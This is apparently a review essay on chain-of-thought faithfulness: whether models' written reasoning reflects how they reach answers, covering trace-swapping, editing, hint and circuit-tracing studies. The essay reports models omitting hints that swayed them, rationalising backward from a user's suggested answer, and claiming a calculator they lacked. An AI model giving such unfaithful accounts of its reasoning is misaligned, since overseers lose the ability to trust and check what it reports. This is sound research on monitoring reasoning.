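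One model learned from 500,000 mazes, each with a correct path and a correct trace. A second learned from the same mazes and paths, but each trace came from a different maze. On new mazes of the same kind, the first model found a valid path 79.9% of the time, the second 83.3%, and a model trained without traces 10.0%. None of the second model's traces was valid for its maze. The difference was larger on more cave-like mazes, where the first model found a valid path 56.2% of the time and the second 89.1%.

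Training on a mixture of correct and swapped traces could give worse results than training on either kind alone, so the team suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. They also found that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the cave model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but lowered the share of its correct paths that came with valid traces from 81.1% to 43.4%.

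This result is strong evidence that a trace can look like the reasoning behind an answer without being so, but weak evidence that the trace carries state. A trace taken from a random other maze contains no information about the current maze, and neither will the traces written by a model that has learned this pattern perfectly. Such a trace can't store intermediate results, so at best it works like filler. Learning to predict search traces might also have taught the network something useful about mazes, whether or not the traces help when it answers.

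Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that the result depends on the task. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained models of 124 million parameters on synthetic school mathematics problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones as well:

| Traces used in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, 20 operations |
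|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 43.5% |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 18.0% |

Here, swapped traces were worse than no traces at all. On the longer problems, accuracy with swapped traces was little better than that of always answering zero, which is right about 15% of the time. This is roughly what the theorems predict if long problems require many steps in sequence, because a trace about something else can't pass results from one step to the next.

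The models trained on lightly shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace either, yet they matched the model trained on correct ones. But validity is a strict standard here, because most of the shuffled trace was still readable. The shuffled block contained the right names and numbers, and the sentences after it were intact. It is more telling that the model trained only on correct traces also wrote invalid ones as the problems got harder. At 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. About half of those traces had no errors of grammar or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity or one that wasn't in the problem.

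### Would a model trained on human text write in code?

All the models in these trace experiments were small and learned their tokens from one artificial task. A large language model is trained on a vast number of human-written arguments before any training that rewards correct answers. In that text, what follows "the total is 20" usually treats the total as 20. Levy and colleagues raise the possibility that training on human language favours tokens that mean what they usually mean. A private code would either go against the patterns in the training text or require extra computation to write and read.

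There is some evidence for this. In a small arithmetic test, *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) found that a model restated an equation in its written steps and then computed from that restatement. Brauer and colleagues found that when DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each value appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang, 2026) compared shorter and longer replies by the same model to the same question, with the same plan. Among the 25 models tested, the extra tokens made essentially no difference to the accuracy of those independently trained to reason. Where longer replies helped other models, the gain came with extra text that checked the work, which is hard to explain if only the number of tokens matters.

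Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar findings after giving further training to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from ordinary text, so model size doesn't fully explain the maze results. However, training on swapped traces shows only that a model can learn to ignore the content of its traces, not that models without such training do so. *Shape of Thought* (2025) used less artificial traces and found that models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters improved after training on reasoning that always reached a wrong answer. Much of that reasoning may still have been sound, since one mistake can make an answer wrong even when the other steps are valid.

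A word can also have a special function in one place and its ordinary meaning everywhere else. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) examined Olmo-3-7B, whose training data is openly available. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in one stage of that data, and starting a reply with "Okay" prompts the model to reason. Editing the data to use a new cue containing the word "chicken" led to comparable accuracy, although "chicken" still referred to a bird or food in other contexts. The word's effect as a cue has nothing to do with its usual meaning, but starting the reasoning is much simpler than encoding its intermediate results, and the reasoning that follows may still be in plain English.

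### What the view predicts

Editing the tokens should often change the answer whether they carry state or accurately describe the reasoning, so paraphrasing them is a clearer way to distinguish the two views. Rewording a step should make little difference if the network uses the step's ordinary meaning, but could destroy information and change the answer if the network uses a code that depends on the exact words.

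Paraphrasing a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes would not settle whether the tokens describe the computation. The answer might change only because the model handles unfamiliar wording badly. It might also stay the same even though the tokens are in code. If a model added 10 to every Catalan number it wrote, replacing "24" with "twenty-four" would preserve the code, and a reader would still take the number to be 24 when it stood for 14.

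On this view, nonsense can also replace readable steps, but the theorems limit which kinds can. Arbitrary symbols can replace words if they vary with the state of the computation and the network has learned to use them. A row of dots can't carry that state, however long it is, because every dot is the same. Dots might help a network find three strings that add up to zero, but they should fail to help it keep track of five cups if the cups are swapped enough times.

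## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A model's written steps can agree with its answer without affecting it, because both may come from the question. If so, the graph's arrows from the steps to the answer are wrong. That would be a serious problem for the views that the graph traces the model's reasoning and that the tokens carry the computation, since both require the steps to affect the answer. The view that the graph records statistical co-occurrence is compatible with either possibility.

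Researchers have mostly investigated this by editing text. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the main methods to two studies from 2023. Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards these suggestions, but their chains of thought never mentioned them. Lanham and colleagues cut the chains short, added mistakes to them and paraphrased them. The effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

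### Four ways to edit

In the earlier example, a model has to add 3 and 4 and double the result, and it writes "7" and then "14". A researcher can cut the chain short by deleting the "7" and making the model answer at once. If it still answers 14, it doesn't need the written step. A researcher can also insert an error by changing the "7" to "9", or replace the whole chain with dots, a correct solution from elsewhere, or an argument for a different answer. Finally, a researcher can keep the chain and change the instruction, for example by adding "I think the answer is 20". If the answer changes, it depends on something besides the text of the chain.

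These tests can give very different results for the same model. Wang, Yao and colleagues (*CASE*, 2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model 500 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. Replacing the model's chain with dots changed only 4.2% of its answers, while replacing it with another model's argument for a different answer changed 96.2%. The model rarely needed its chain to answer these questions, but it nearly always followed a chain that contradicted its answer.

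The results also depend on whether the model has to answer immediately after the edit, working with the edited text, or can keep writing. If it can keep writing, it may detect an error or redo the calculation.

### Inferring a causal structure

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used such edits to work out which of four causal structures a model follows on a given task:

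| Structure | Does the chain affect the answer? | Does the instruction affect it directly? | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons from the steps |
| Common cause | No | Yes | The steps justify an answer reached another way |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of the two |
| Isolation | No | No | The answer comes straight from the question, or is random |

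To test the chain's effect, the team either supplied a correct chain or corrupted the model's own. They corrupted mathematical solutions by replacing the numbers with random ones, and logical arguments by negating the last third of the statements. To test the instruction's direct effect, they kept the chain fixed and either reworded the instruction or added a suggestion that a wrong answer was correct.

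They counted an effect as real if it changed the model's accuracy significantly by McNemar's test, with p below 0.01. If b answers change from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the usual form of the test computes

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a large value means that the changes are too one-sided to be due to chance. These are some of the accuracies for GPT-3.5:

| | Addition | Word problems (GSM8K) | Multiplication |
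|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78.2% | 74.2% | 45.4% |
| Correct chain supplied | 76.8% | 100.0% | 63.8% |
| Numbers in the chain randomised | 76.4% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Wrong answer suggested, chain kept | 22.8% | 74.6% | 41.2% |

On addition, the chain of thought made no significant difference to accuracy but the suggestion had a large effect, so Bao and colleagues inferred a common cause. GPT-3.5 got almost a quarter of the sums wrong even when given the correct steps. On the word problems, they inferred a causal chain. On multiplication, they inferred a full connection because the suggestion significantly lowered accuracy, from 64.2% to 48.8%, when the model had a correct chain of thought.

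GPT-3.5 could have scored 100% on word problems with correct chains and almost nothing with randomised ones just by copying the final number, since the last step of a solution usually contains the answer. A token graph would then need only one strong arrow, from that number to the answer, and the test would provide no information about the arrows between earlier steps.

A model whose steps form a causal chain in this sense may still use the question when it answers. Bao and colleagues changed the wording of the instruction and the suggestions in it, but not the question. When Wang and colleagues changed the question and kept the written steps the same, 35.8% of Llama's answers on ARC-Easy changed.

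Across four models and six tasks, Bao and colleagues inferred a causal chain in 4 of 24 cases, a common cause in 5, a full connection in 10 and isolation in 5. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with reasoning models, which write a long passage of thinking before a shorter solution and an answer. They inferred a causal chain in 19 of 30 cases for reasoning models and 9 of 30 for ordinary ones. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, each had a causal chain on five of the six tasks. Three smaller models trained to imitate R1's outputs each had one on three tasks, as did an ordinary Qwen model.

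In R1, corrupting the solution significantly lowered accuracy on all six tasks, while corrupting the thinking did not significantly lower it on any. But the thinking may still have mattered a great deal. Fu and colleagues left the solution intact when they edited the thinking, so R1 could still read the answer from the solution. They therefore measured only the thinking's direct effect. Its total effect also includes its influence on what the solution said.

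### What a non-significant effect means

A non-significant effect, one the experiment couldn't distinguish from zero, may still be large enough to matter. When Fu and colleagues suggested wrong answers to R1 on 500 addition problems, its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 97.8%, a loss of nine correct answers, which they counted as an effect. When they corrupted GPT-4's chains of thought on FOLIO, a set of 204 logic problems, they counted no effect, although its accuracy fell from 68.6% to 63.7%, a loss of ten correct answers.

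The difference in sample sizes is only part of the explanation. McNemar's test compares the net change with the total number of changes, and a loss of ten correct answers with no gains would have been significant. Corrupting the chains must therefore also have turned some of GPT-4's wrong answers into right ones. More answers changed than the fall in accuracy suggests, yet the inferred structure has no arrow from the chain to the answer. The test also misses any edit that replaces one wrong answer with another, because accuracy stays the same.

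Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the non-significant effects are not zero and that every model probably mixes reasoning with justification. Their categories are also rather unstable. Seven of the 24 combinations of model and task that both studies classified changed category. GPT-4's structure on the word problems, for example, went from a causal chain to isolation. This may be partly because the later study no longer tested the effect of supplying correct chains. The categories are best treated as rough summaries, and the effect sizes are more informative.

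### Cutting the chain short

If a model settles on its answer early, most of its later steps can't have contributed to the choice. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, looked for when this happens. After every sentence of reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends the model's thinking and made the model answer. This gave them a sequence of answers, starting with the one the model gave before any reasoning.

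For Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, they report that the answer changed in only 32% of cases, averaged over four kinds of task. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The answer never changed in 97.7% of cases when the model chose a software tool, 58.6% when it answered multiple-choice questions, 53.5% when it wrote a search query, and only 19.4% when it solved mathematical problems with numerical answers. The title's claim therefore applies much better to choosing tools than to solving mathematical problems.

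An unchanged answer is also weak evidence that the reasoning had no effect. For multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable option, so they would have recorded no change if its probability rose from 0.4 to 0.99 as the model reasoned. Checking a calculation and finding no mistake also leaves the answer as it was, although finding one would have changed it. Forcing early answers can also miss a turning point, as it did in Bogdan and colleagues' base-16 problem.

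The best evidence that much of the later text is unnecessary comes from stopping the model early. Datta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the hidden states whether the model had reached its final answer. On Qwen3-4B, stopping at the predicted point saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than 2%, so the model usually didn't need those tokens on these tasks. On the mathematical problems, the answer usually changed along the way, so some of the steps before that point must have mattered.

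### Inserting an error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether models follow a mistake in their own reasoning. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. Sometimes the model silently carried on with the correct reasoning, and sometimes it pointed out the error and fixed it. In the remaining cases, the error carried through to a wrong answer. This table shows how often that happened, with the model's ordinary accuracy on the benchmark in brackets:

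| | GSM8K (word problems) | MMLU (general knowledge) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Jia and Mu conclude that written steps are decorative on tasks that are easy for a model and "load-bearing" on tasks that are hard for it. DeepSeek's results on MMLU and GSM8K fit this hypothesis, although Jia and Mu regard the model as a partial exception. It was more accurate on MMLU, and errors carried through less often there. The hypothesis has more trouble explaining differences between models, because DeepSeek was much less accurate than Llama on BIG-Bench Hard yet far less likely to follow an error. Jia and Mu attribute this to DeepSeek's training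 in reasoning, which may have taught it to check its work.

Some of these rates are probably too high. Two people independently labelled a sample of Gemma's continuations, and in the randomly chosen part they judged that errors had carried through in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the study's own labels. The benchmarks kept the same order, with 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K. Jia and Mu consider the differences between MMLU subjects their cleanest evidence, because all MMLU questions have the same format. The rates ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

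The kind of error could also have caused the pattern, since the main experiment used numerical errors only on GSM8K. Jia and Mu therefore put numerical errors into a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, and 64.5% of them carried through in Gemma. They also put verbal errors, such as confidently stating a wrong answer, into GSM8K solutions, and only 6.5% carried through. In their statistical model, task difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. The kind of error still matters a lot on some tasks, such as multistep arithmetic, where only 18.6% of verbal errors carried through.

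"Decorative" is too strong a word for the written steps on the easy tasks. After the corrupted step, the model writes new steps, and its answer may depend heavily on those. If the corrupted step has "9" in place of "7" and the model then writes "doubling 7 gives 14", the error hasn't carried forward, but the answer may still come from the text. The experiment shows that the model can recover from one bad step, but not that it would have reached the answer without writing.

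Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, removed this chance to recover. They also corrupted one step and deleted the rest, but then measured the model's preference for the correct answer without letting it write anything more. If m is the margin by which the best correct token outscores the best wrong one before the softmax, their measure is

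100 × (m with the original chain − m with the corrupted chain) / |m with the original chain|

A fall in the margin from 4 to 1 gives 75. (They also divide both margins by a constant for each model, to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out.)

On GSM8K, the measure averaged 61.5 for the same Gemma model in which Jia and Mu found that only 3.9% of errors led to a wrong answer. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a smaller margin can still favour the right answer and because Ye and colleagues also removed the later steps. But both fit the explanation that Gemma relies on its written steps and replaces a bad one when it has the chance.

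On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems about invented creatures, Gemma's average was −52.5, although it answered 99% of them correctly. Its preference for the right answer grew when the researchers corrupted and shortened the chain. Ye and colleagues describe this as post-hoc rationalisation, in which the chain doesn't drive the answer. But the large negative average means the chain did influence Gemma's preference between the answers, in the opposite direction from the one a reader would expect.

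Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through the chain, after which steps contribute little. They define it as the step where corruption has its largest average effect. In their table, only three of the nine combinations of model and task fall in that range. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on PrOntoQA, the largest effect comes at the last of 16 steps, so there are no later steps where the influence could fade. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that a small effect at one step might only mean that the earlier steps were already enough.

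Jia and Mu found the opposite trend. Errors a quarter of the way through the chain carried through 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors three-quarters of the way through. The two results are compatible, because a late error may have replaced the number the model needs when it has to answer immediately, while an early error can affect more steps when the model can continue.

### Hidden states formed under the instruction

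All these tests treat the chain as text, but the network reads it as hidden states, which also depend on everything before the chain. Wang and colleagues consider a chain faithful if, once the text of the chain is fixed, the instruction makes no further difference to the answer. With z for the instruction, x for the chain and y for the answer, this means

P(y | z, x) = P(y | x)

To encourage this, their method (also called CASE) trains the model to follow its chain, then stops the answer tokens from attending to the question, just as the causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones.

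Blocking attention doesn't guarantee that the equation holds, as Wang and colleagues point out. The network computed the hidden states of the chain while it could still attend to the question. If h stands for those hidden states, the block guarantees only that

P(y | z, h) = P(y | h)

The answer can therefore still depend on a result that the network computed from the question and stored at a word's position, whatever the word is. Wang and colleagues count this as influence through the chain, but a reader of the chain wouldn't see it, and a token graph would show it as a direct arrow from the question to the answer.

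They compared blocking attention with deleting the question before the model answered, so the network had to recompute the chain's hidden states without it. On ARC-Easy, accuracy was 94.4% with blocking and 93.8% with deletion. On a harder set, it was 86.8% and 85.6%. With 500 questions each, these differences could easily be due to chance, so on these tasks the text of the chain was nearly enough by itself. Other tasks may depend more on the hidden states.

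Blocking also shows that many answers had relied directly on the question. Replacing the chain with dots changed 4.2% of Llama's ARC-Easy answers without blocking and 61.0% with it, without any extra training. The other 39% stayed the same, although the answer could no longer draw directly on the question and the chain contained only dots. The hidden states at the dots may have carried information from the question, and the model also still had access to the answer options, which sometimes reveal the correct answer.

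Some of this study's scores are hard to interpret. When the team deleted the question from a trained model's input, switching to a different question still changed 20.2% of the answers, even though the model could read neither question. The answer options or random sampling may have caused these changes, and may also account for some of the 35.8% in the original model.

### Influences the text leaves out

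A chain can affect the answer and still omit something important. To measure how often this happens, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, find the cases where it changes the answer, and check whether the chain mentions it. According to Young, Chen and colleagues ran this test on two reasoning models and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

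Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints included a user's stated opinion, a visual pattern and information about how the answer would be graded. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged these hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Of the six kinds, models acknowledged appeals to consistency least often, at 35.5%. These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

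A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final replies. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. A simpler possibility is that the final reply is a short summary that leaves out most of the thinking, including the hint.

A chain that omits a hint may still be how the hint affected the answer. Suppose a prompt contains a hint that B is correct. Without the hint, the model writes an argument for A. With it, the model writes an argument for B that never mentions the hint. The probability of answering B might be:

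| | Chain argues for A | Chain argues for B |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Hint | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The total effect of the hint is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Its direct effect, with the argument for A kept in place, is 0.05. Its indirect effect, measured by giving the model the chain that the hint would have produced but not the hint itself, is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Nearly all the hint's influence therefore passes through a chain that doesn't mention it, and the arrow from the chain to the answer is correct.

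In a model with a large direct effect, the hint would change the answer even if the chain argued for A. GPT-3.5 behaved this way on addition, where suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 22.8% with the chain unchanged. DeepSeek-R1 seems closer to the model in the table. When Fu and colleagues kept its thinking and solution fixed, suggesting a wrong answer reduced its accuracy by less than 2% on every task. If that also holds for the hints Chen and colleagues used, most of the hints R1 did not mention must have worked through its written reasoning. This is only an inference, because the two studies used different questions. Measuring both effects in the same cases would test it.

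A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint is a poor explanation of the answer, even when the hint works entirely through the chain. Someone who read only the argument for B wouldn't expect the model to choose A without the hint. A token graph that includes the prompt can be more informative than the text alone, because it could show the hint's influence with an arrow from the hint to the start of the argument.

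### Unnatural edits and redundant steps

In all these experiments, the network may treat edited text differently from its own. Ye and colleagues tried to limit this problem by discarding corrupted chains whose perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, was too high. But for two of their three tasks, they allowed a perplexity up to 3.5 times that of the original. Jia and Mu accept that their edits are unnatural, but argue that the experiment is still relevant when a model has to continue from text it didn't write, such as a faulty search result. That is a good reason to study such edits, but it doesn't show that the model treats them like its own text.

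Redundancy can have the opposite effect and hide real influence. Llama's answers on ARC-Easy hardly changed when dots replaced the chain, but this shows only that the question alone was enough. When both are available, the model may still take its answer from the chain. Repeated results can also hide influence, as can mistakes that the model later corrects.

The first objection doesn't apply to mistakes that models make on their own. Bao and colleagues compared the models' unedited chains with their answers. On addition, they report that more than 60% of GPT-3.5's incorrect chains led to correct answers, as did 74% of GPT-4's. On the word problems, they checked 200 chains by hand for each model and found that every chain matched its answer. For GPT-3.5, this agrees with the editing results, in which the chain mattered for word problems but not for addition. However, the addition figures depend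 on how well GPT-3.5 converted each chain into equations, so some of the apparent mistakes may be conversion errors.

This approach works only where models make enough mistakes. As a model gets better at a task, it writes fewer wrong steps, so researchers have to rely more on edits to find out whether the answer depends on the correct ones.

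## Do the computations inside the network match the graph over tokens?

Researchers can't tell by editing the text whether a network doubles 7 by column addition or looks up the answer in a memorised list. To find out which kind of network a real language model resembles, they have to read or change its hidden states.

A token graph matches the internal mechanism if its nodes correspond to results the network computes and its arrows to how one result leads to another. The match can fail if the network computes something it never writes, prepares a later word before choosing the earlier ones, or describes a calculation it never performed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found an example of each in a single model in 2025.

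### Reading and replacing hidden states

Probing tests whether a hidden state contains a particular value, such as the result of a sum. A researcher runs the model on thousands of problems, records the hidden state at one position and layer, and trains a simple classifier to predict the value from it. For a single digit, a linear probe computes

predicted digit = the d with the largest value of w(d) · h + b(d)

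where h is the hidden state, and w(d) and b(d) are a vector and a number learned for each digit d. If the probe is accurate on new problems, the hidden state contains the digit in a form that is easy to extract. That doesn't mean the network itself extracts it.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 80 yes-or-no questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer in a fictional world. A linear probe on the models' activations recovered the answer that the premises supported at least 96.9% of the time, but the models themselves gave that answer between 35% and 52.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored at least 30 percentage points lower than the original, so the original hadn't simply memorised its examples.

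Ding and Zhang then changed the hidden state along the direction that separated the two answers on ordinary questions, which moved the models' accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Ding and Zhang describe the models as encoding the right answer but failing to express it. A more cautious reading is that a network has to represent an odd premise in some form to process it, so finding the premise in the hidden state doesn't show that the network had reached the right conclusion.

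Activation patching is a better test of what the network uses. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from the first run into the same place in the second, and lets the computation continue. If the second run then gives the first prompt's answer, the copied state contained something that determined the answer. Like replacing a word, this is an intervention, but it changes the hidden state and can leave the text unchanged.

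A patch replaces the entire hidden state, so a success doesn't show which part of it mattered. A failure may only mean that the network had the same information somewhere else. The choice of layer also matters. Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had answered wrongly and replaced the hidden state at the final position and layer 27 with the one from a matching common-sense question. This corrected 57% of the answers. But the model has only 28 layers, and so late in the network the hidden state at the final position is almost the answer itself, so copying it reveals little about how the model reached that answer.

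### How circuit tracing works

To use a probe or a patch, a researcher needs some idea of what to look for. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe a method that produces candidates for both the intermediate results and the connections between them. They call its output an attribution graph, the same name Walker and Ewetz use, but its nodes are mostly learned features inside the network, while the nodes in Walker and Ewetz's graph are tokens or sentences.

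The method begins by training a second set of components, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the network's feed-forward parts. Each transcoder feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one:

features at layer k = JumpReLU(E(k) × hidden state at layer k)

estimated output at layer m = sum over layers k ≤ m of D(k, m) × features at layer k

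E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the difference between the estimated and real outputs, plus a penalty for having many features active at once, so only around a hundred features are active at each token. People can often work out what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it. For example, a feature might be active when the text mentions Texas, or just before the model writes "Austin".

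The imitation is imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer model with its feed-forward parts replaced by their largest transcoder, it agreed with the original about the most likely next token on half of a varied set of prompts. (They left out tokens that the original got wrong or was very sure of.) To study one prompt, they therefore add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also freeze the attention weights at the values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the features affect each other linearly:

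weight of the arrow from s to t = activation of s × connection strength from s to t

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", while a "capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a strength of 0.2. Multiplying activation by strength gives the arrows weights of 1.0 and 0.6, so the "Austin" feature receives an input of 1.6. These weights can be negative, and they add up to the input the feature actually receives, whereas CAGE's normalised weights add up to one however weak the real influences are. The error nodes show how much of the computation the features leave unexplained.

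The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to about a tenth of its nodes, which by their measure loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. A person then groups related features and labels the groups.

The graph is only a hypothesis at first, because the corrected model could produce the right output by a different mechanism from the original's. Researchers test it by suppressing or activating features in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one feature and recorded the change in another, the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. Agreement was good one layer after an intervention but got considerably worse over later layers.

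*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features.

### Dallas and the unwritten "Texas"

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model writes "Austin". The graphs below are simplified, and italics mark groups of features that correspond to no written word:

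| Token graph | Internal graph |
|---|---|
| Dallas → Austin | Dallas → *Texas* → *say Austin* → Austin |
| capital → Austin | capital → *say a capital* → *say Austin* → Austin |
| | Dallas → Austin, without passing through *Texas* |

The graph of the network's computations and the graph over tokens both lead from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", but the token graph has no node for Texas because neither the prompt nor the reply contains the word. Editing the prompt can't show whether the network uses Texas as an intermediate step. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes the answer to "Sacramento", but a network that had only memorised which state capital goes with each city would give the same answer.

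Intervening on the features can show whether the network identifies the state first or goes straight from city to capital. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features also weakened, while the features for saying a capital hardly changed. Suppressing the capital features weakened the features for saying a capital but hardly changed the Texas features. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contained "Dallas". If the network went straight from city to capital, it would have no Texas features to swap.

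The trace also contains direct connections from the Dallas features to "Austin", which Lindsey and colleagues interpret as a shortcut that operates alongside the two-step route. "Dallas" and "Austin" often appear in the same texts, so we would expect such a connection if the graph were a record of co-occurrence. The single arrow in the token graph combines the shortcut with the two-step inference. We can't tell from the swap how much each normally contributes, because Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which is a stronger change than switching them off.

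If the model had first written that Dallas is in Texas, the token graph would have included the missing node, as in the graph that Info Lens drew from generated text. But the answer still may not have come from the written word "Texas", because the network can also work out the state internally.

### Addition and the explanation that came afterwards

The model correctly completes "36+59=" with "95". Internally, one group of features estimates the size of the sum, while another works out its last digit:

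| Token graph | Internal graph |
|---|---|
| 36, 59 → 95 | 36, 59 → *sum is near 92* → 95 |
| | final 6, final 9 → *6 + 9* → *sum ends in 5* → 95 |
| 36, 59, 95 → explanation | not traced |

The features for adding a final 6 and a final 9 work like an entry in a memorised addition table. Neither group of features is enough alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They traced the 95 in this longer exchange and found the same groups of features as before.

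The token graph has the order right here. The model wrote its explanation after the answer, so no arrow can run from "carried the 1" to "95". It would be a mistake to read the explanation as a record of how the model got the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. This supports Levy and colleagues' warning about reading tokens as a description of the computation. A chain of thought written before the answer is different, because if the model had written out the carrying first, it could have used that text to produce the answer.

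The real model also doesn't closely match either of the two imaginary networks. It looks up single-digit sums, as the network with the memorised list looks up doubles, but it combines them with an estimate, so it can add numbers without needing a memorised total.

The same features were active in a text that doesn't look like addition, a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in which the model had to predict the year, 1995. That year is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded, so the features for adding 6 and 9 were active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced them with features for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A token graph would have arrows from "Polymer" and "36" to "1995", and most people would read those as a memorised association between words.

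### Rhyme and the word chosen in advance

The model completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

| Token graph | Internal graph |
|---|---|
| grab it → like | it → *rabbit*, *habit* at the line break → like |
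| carrot, grab it, like, starving → rabbit | *rabbit* at the line break → *say rabbit* → rabbit |

The word "rabbit" comes last in the text, but a representation of it helped determine the words before it. Suppressing the rabbit features changed "like" to a transition that suited "habit". In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the chosen word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break.

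This doesn't break the rule that later tokens can't influence earlier ones. The network uses the first line to compute the candidate words and stores them in the hidden states at the line break, where later positions can retrieve them through attention. The plan also doesn't confound a properly measured arrow from "like" to "rabbit", because a researcher who changes only "like" keeps the rest of the prefix fixed. But the arrow can be correct and still mislead about why the model wrote "like". It can suggest that the line happened to lead to "rabbit", when the model wrote "like" in order to end the line with that word.

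The line break is also a real example of a position that matters more than its token. The hidden states there hold the plan for the rhyme and the character itself means very little, so the rhyme might survive if a researcher replaced the line break with another mark.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have no features for some of the planned words.

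### Working backwards from a suggested answer

The clearest evidence about chains of thought comes from two further problems. In one, the model had to calculate the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed it using the square root of 64, as its text implied. In the other, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. The user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and the trace showed that it got this number by dividing 4 by 5.

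The chain of thought therefore derives the final answer from the cosine, although the model had internally worked backward from the suggested answer to get the cosine. When Lindsey and colleagues varied the suggestion, the model's answer to the cosine problem always matched it, but the model still correctly computed the square root of 64. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8.

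In this case, a token graph that includes the prompt would be more informative than the text alone. It would have an arrow from the user's "4" to "0.8", which would give a reader reason to doubt the calculation. A graph that started at the model's first written step would leave out this arrow.

When it wasn't given a suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation in the trace, although they can't rule out that their method missed one.

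### What the traces leave out

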